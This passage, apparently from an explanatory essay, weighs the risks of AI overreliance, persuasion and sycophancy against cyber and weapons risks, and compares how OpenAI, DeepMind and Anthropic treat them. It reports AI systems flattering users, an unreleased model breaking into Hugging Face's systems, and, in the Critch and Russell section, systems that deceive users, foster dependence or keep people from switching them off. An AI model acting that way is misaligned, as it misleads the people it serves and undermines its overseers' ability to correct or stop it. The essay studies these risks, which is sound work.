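A 5% chance of catastrophe from overreliance within five years seems high given the evidence in the previous section, partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. The experts could count more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about $83 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Bad advice about money and health could conceivably cost people that much over five years, though few would call it a catastrophe.

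The estimates may also be too high. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures like this, because the risks probably overlap and experts weren't asked for a joint estimate. They also describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as tested forecasts. Still, it would be hard to argue from this survey that experts underestimate the danger from overreliance.

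### What companies must do before a release

In its original framework for severe risks, OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the "high" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it.

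OpenAI gave two reasons. It thinks many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and it decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI doesn't explain which of the five criteria persuasion fails, so the last column below is a judgement based on the evidence about persuasion, flattery and dependence.

| Criterion | What it requires | Do these harms meet it? |
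|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Arguably, though the paths are long |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly: trials measure changed opinions, not deaths |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possibly |
| Net new | Something people couldn't do with the tools of 2021 | Partly: propaganda is old, but personal conversation with a billion people is new |
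| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Mostly not |

The severity criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because its threshold of "thousands" is far below the catalogues' ten million. If bad chatbot replies to people in crisis caused two extra suicides a year for every million users, 1.2 billion users would mean 2,400 deaths a year. The world's suicide rate is roughly 90 per million a year, so this would be an increase of about 2%, probably too small to notice in national statistics. Nobody knows whether chatbots have any such effect, and they may prevent more suicides than they cause.

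The last criterion is the main obstacle because it excludes almost any harm that builds up slowly and that somebody could in principle correct, much as Ord's definition of catastrophe left out the accumulative kind. The criterion is a sensible way to choose which dangers justify holding back a model at the last minute, but the harms it excludes aren't necessarily small.

OpenAI also keeps a second list, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but that it wants to study because they might contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear threats to this list, but not persuasion. Manipulation appears there only in an entry on models that act alone for long periods, which mentions "successful social engineering attacks when needed", meaning tricking people in the course of something like a cyberattack. This is very similar to social manipulation as Bostrom and Sotala described it.

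Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion at the time. Nine days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old framework probably wouldn't have stopped that release either, because it tracked how well a model could persuade people, not whether the model told them what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI still has other rules on persuasion and flattery. It said it would deal with persuasion by limiting the use of its products for political campaigns and lobbying, investigating misuse, and applying its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It has also promised to let sycophancy block a release, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. These promises may do more for ordinary users than the old persuasion category did, but they have no published thresholds,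 so outsiders can't easily tell when OpenAI has broken one.

Google DeepMind added a level for "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. According to the wording quoted by Winsome Marketing, it applies to a model that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where severe additional harm could reasonably result. This standard is hard to test because the definition refers to change "over the course of interactions", whereas nearly all the published experiments on political persuasion measured one conversation. A test would also have to connect changed beliefs to severe harm, which was not part of those experiments. Because the definition covers misuse, it would seem to exclude a model that flatters millions of people without anyone intending it to.

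Anthropic made no commitments on persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. In a footnote, it acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. That version of the policy didn't make sycophancy or disempowerment a formal condition of release either, though Anthropic has produced some of the best evidence on these harms. It tests new models for sycophancy and publishes the results, and it took part in the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations.

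OpenAI's rules may change again, since it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, was close to the critical level for cyberattacks. The changes described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, security and safeguards earlier in development, not persuasion. When OpenAI placed Astra at the critical level on September 1, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

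### Has attention swung too far?

The events of 2026 make a good case for putting cyberattacks first. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By contrast, a flattering assistant does its damage slowly, and the company can replace it. Someone hiring one more safety engineer could reasonably assign that person to cybersecurity or biological weapons. OpenAI says it sets its threshold high for a similar reason, to make sure the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

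Some evidence also suggests that people worry about overreliance more than they think its severity warrants. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three biggest concerns, overreliance came 8th, twelve places above its rank for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about something the severity scale missed. News coverage could add to the first effect, because a family's lawsuit makes a better news story than a test of whether a model can help grow a virus. Booth (2026) of *TIME* reports a steady rise in recorded incidents that include delusions linked to chatbots, in a database that depends on media reports.

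But worry doesn't necessarily lead to research, and the little evidence on research priorities points the other way. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored areas of AI safety and security research by multiplying importance by the chance of progress. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of the scores seem to rest on only four ratings each, and they measure what specialists think is promising rather than what gets funded. Spending is hard to divide between these harms and others, because a project on making models honest could count as work on flattery or on scheming machines. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks were still the experts' most common top concern, chosen by 26.8%.

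The main reply, based on the overlap in that example, is that the two kinds of work can share methods. Critch and Russell say that a system that learns from users' feedback or engagement may trick people into thinking it is more helpful than it is, create problems that make them rely on it more, or keep them from switching it off. The first resembles flattery, the second could produce dependence, and the third is the classic fear about a superintelligent machine.

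One remedy Critch and Russell discuss would apply to all three. In an "assistance game", the system's goal is to serve what a person wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and learns from how the person behaves. Deceiving the person would then be a bad strategy, because it would spoil the system's evidence. They admit that in its simplest form the method doesn't deal with a system that changes what the person wants. A companion could make someone prefer its company to their friends' and still meet its goal by serving that new preference.

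Other methods carry over as well. Researchers who can tell types of sycophancy apart inside a model could use similar tools to look for deception, and testing whether a model tells users unwelcome truths is good practice for testing whether it tells them to its developers. Other work is less useful against dangers such as an engineered virus. Finding out whether AI companions leave people lonelier takes months of work with volunteers, and measuring the variety of opinion takes large surveys repeated over years. But these studies need psychologists and survey researchers, few of whom would otherwise be testing models for help with biological weapons, so they probably divert less effort from work on the other dangers than a simple count of projects would suggest.
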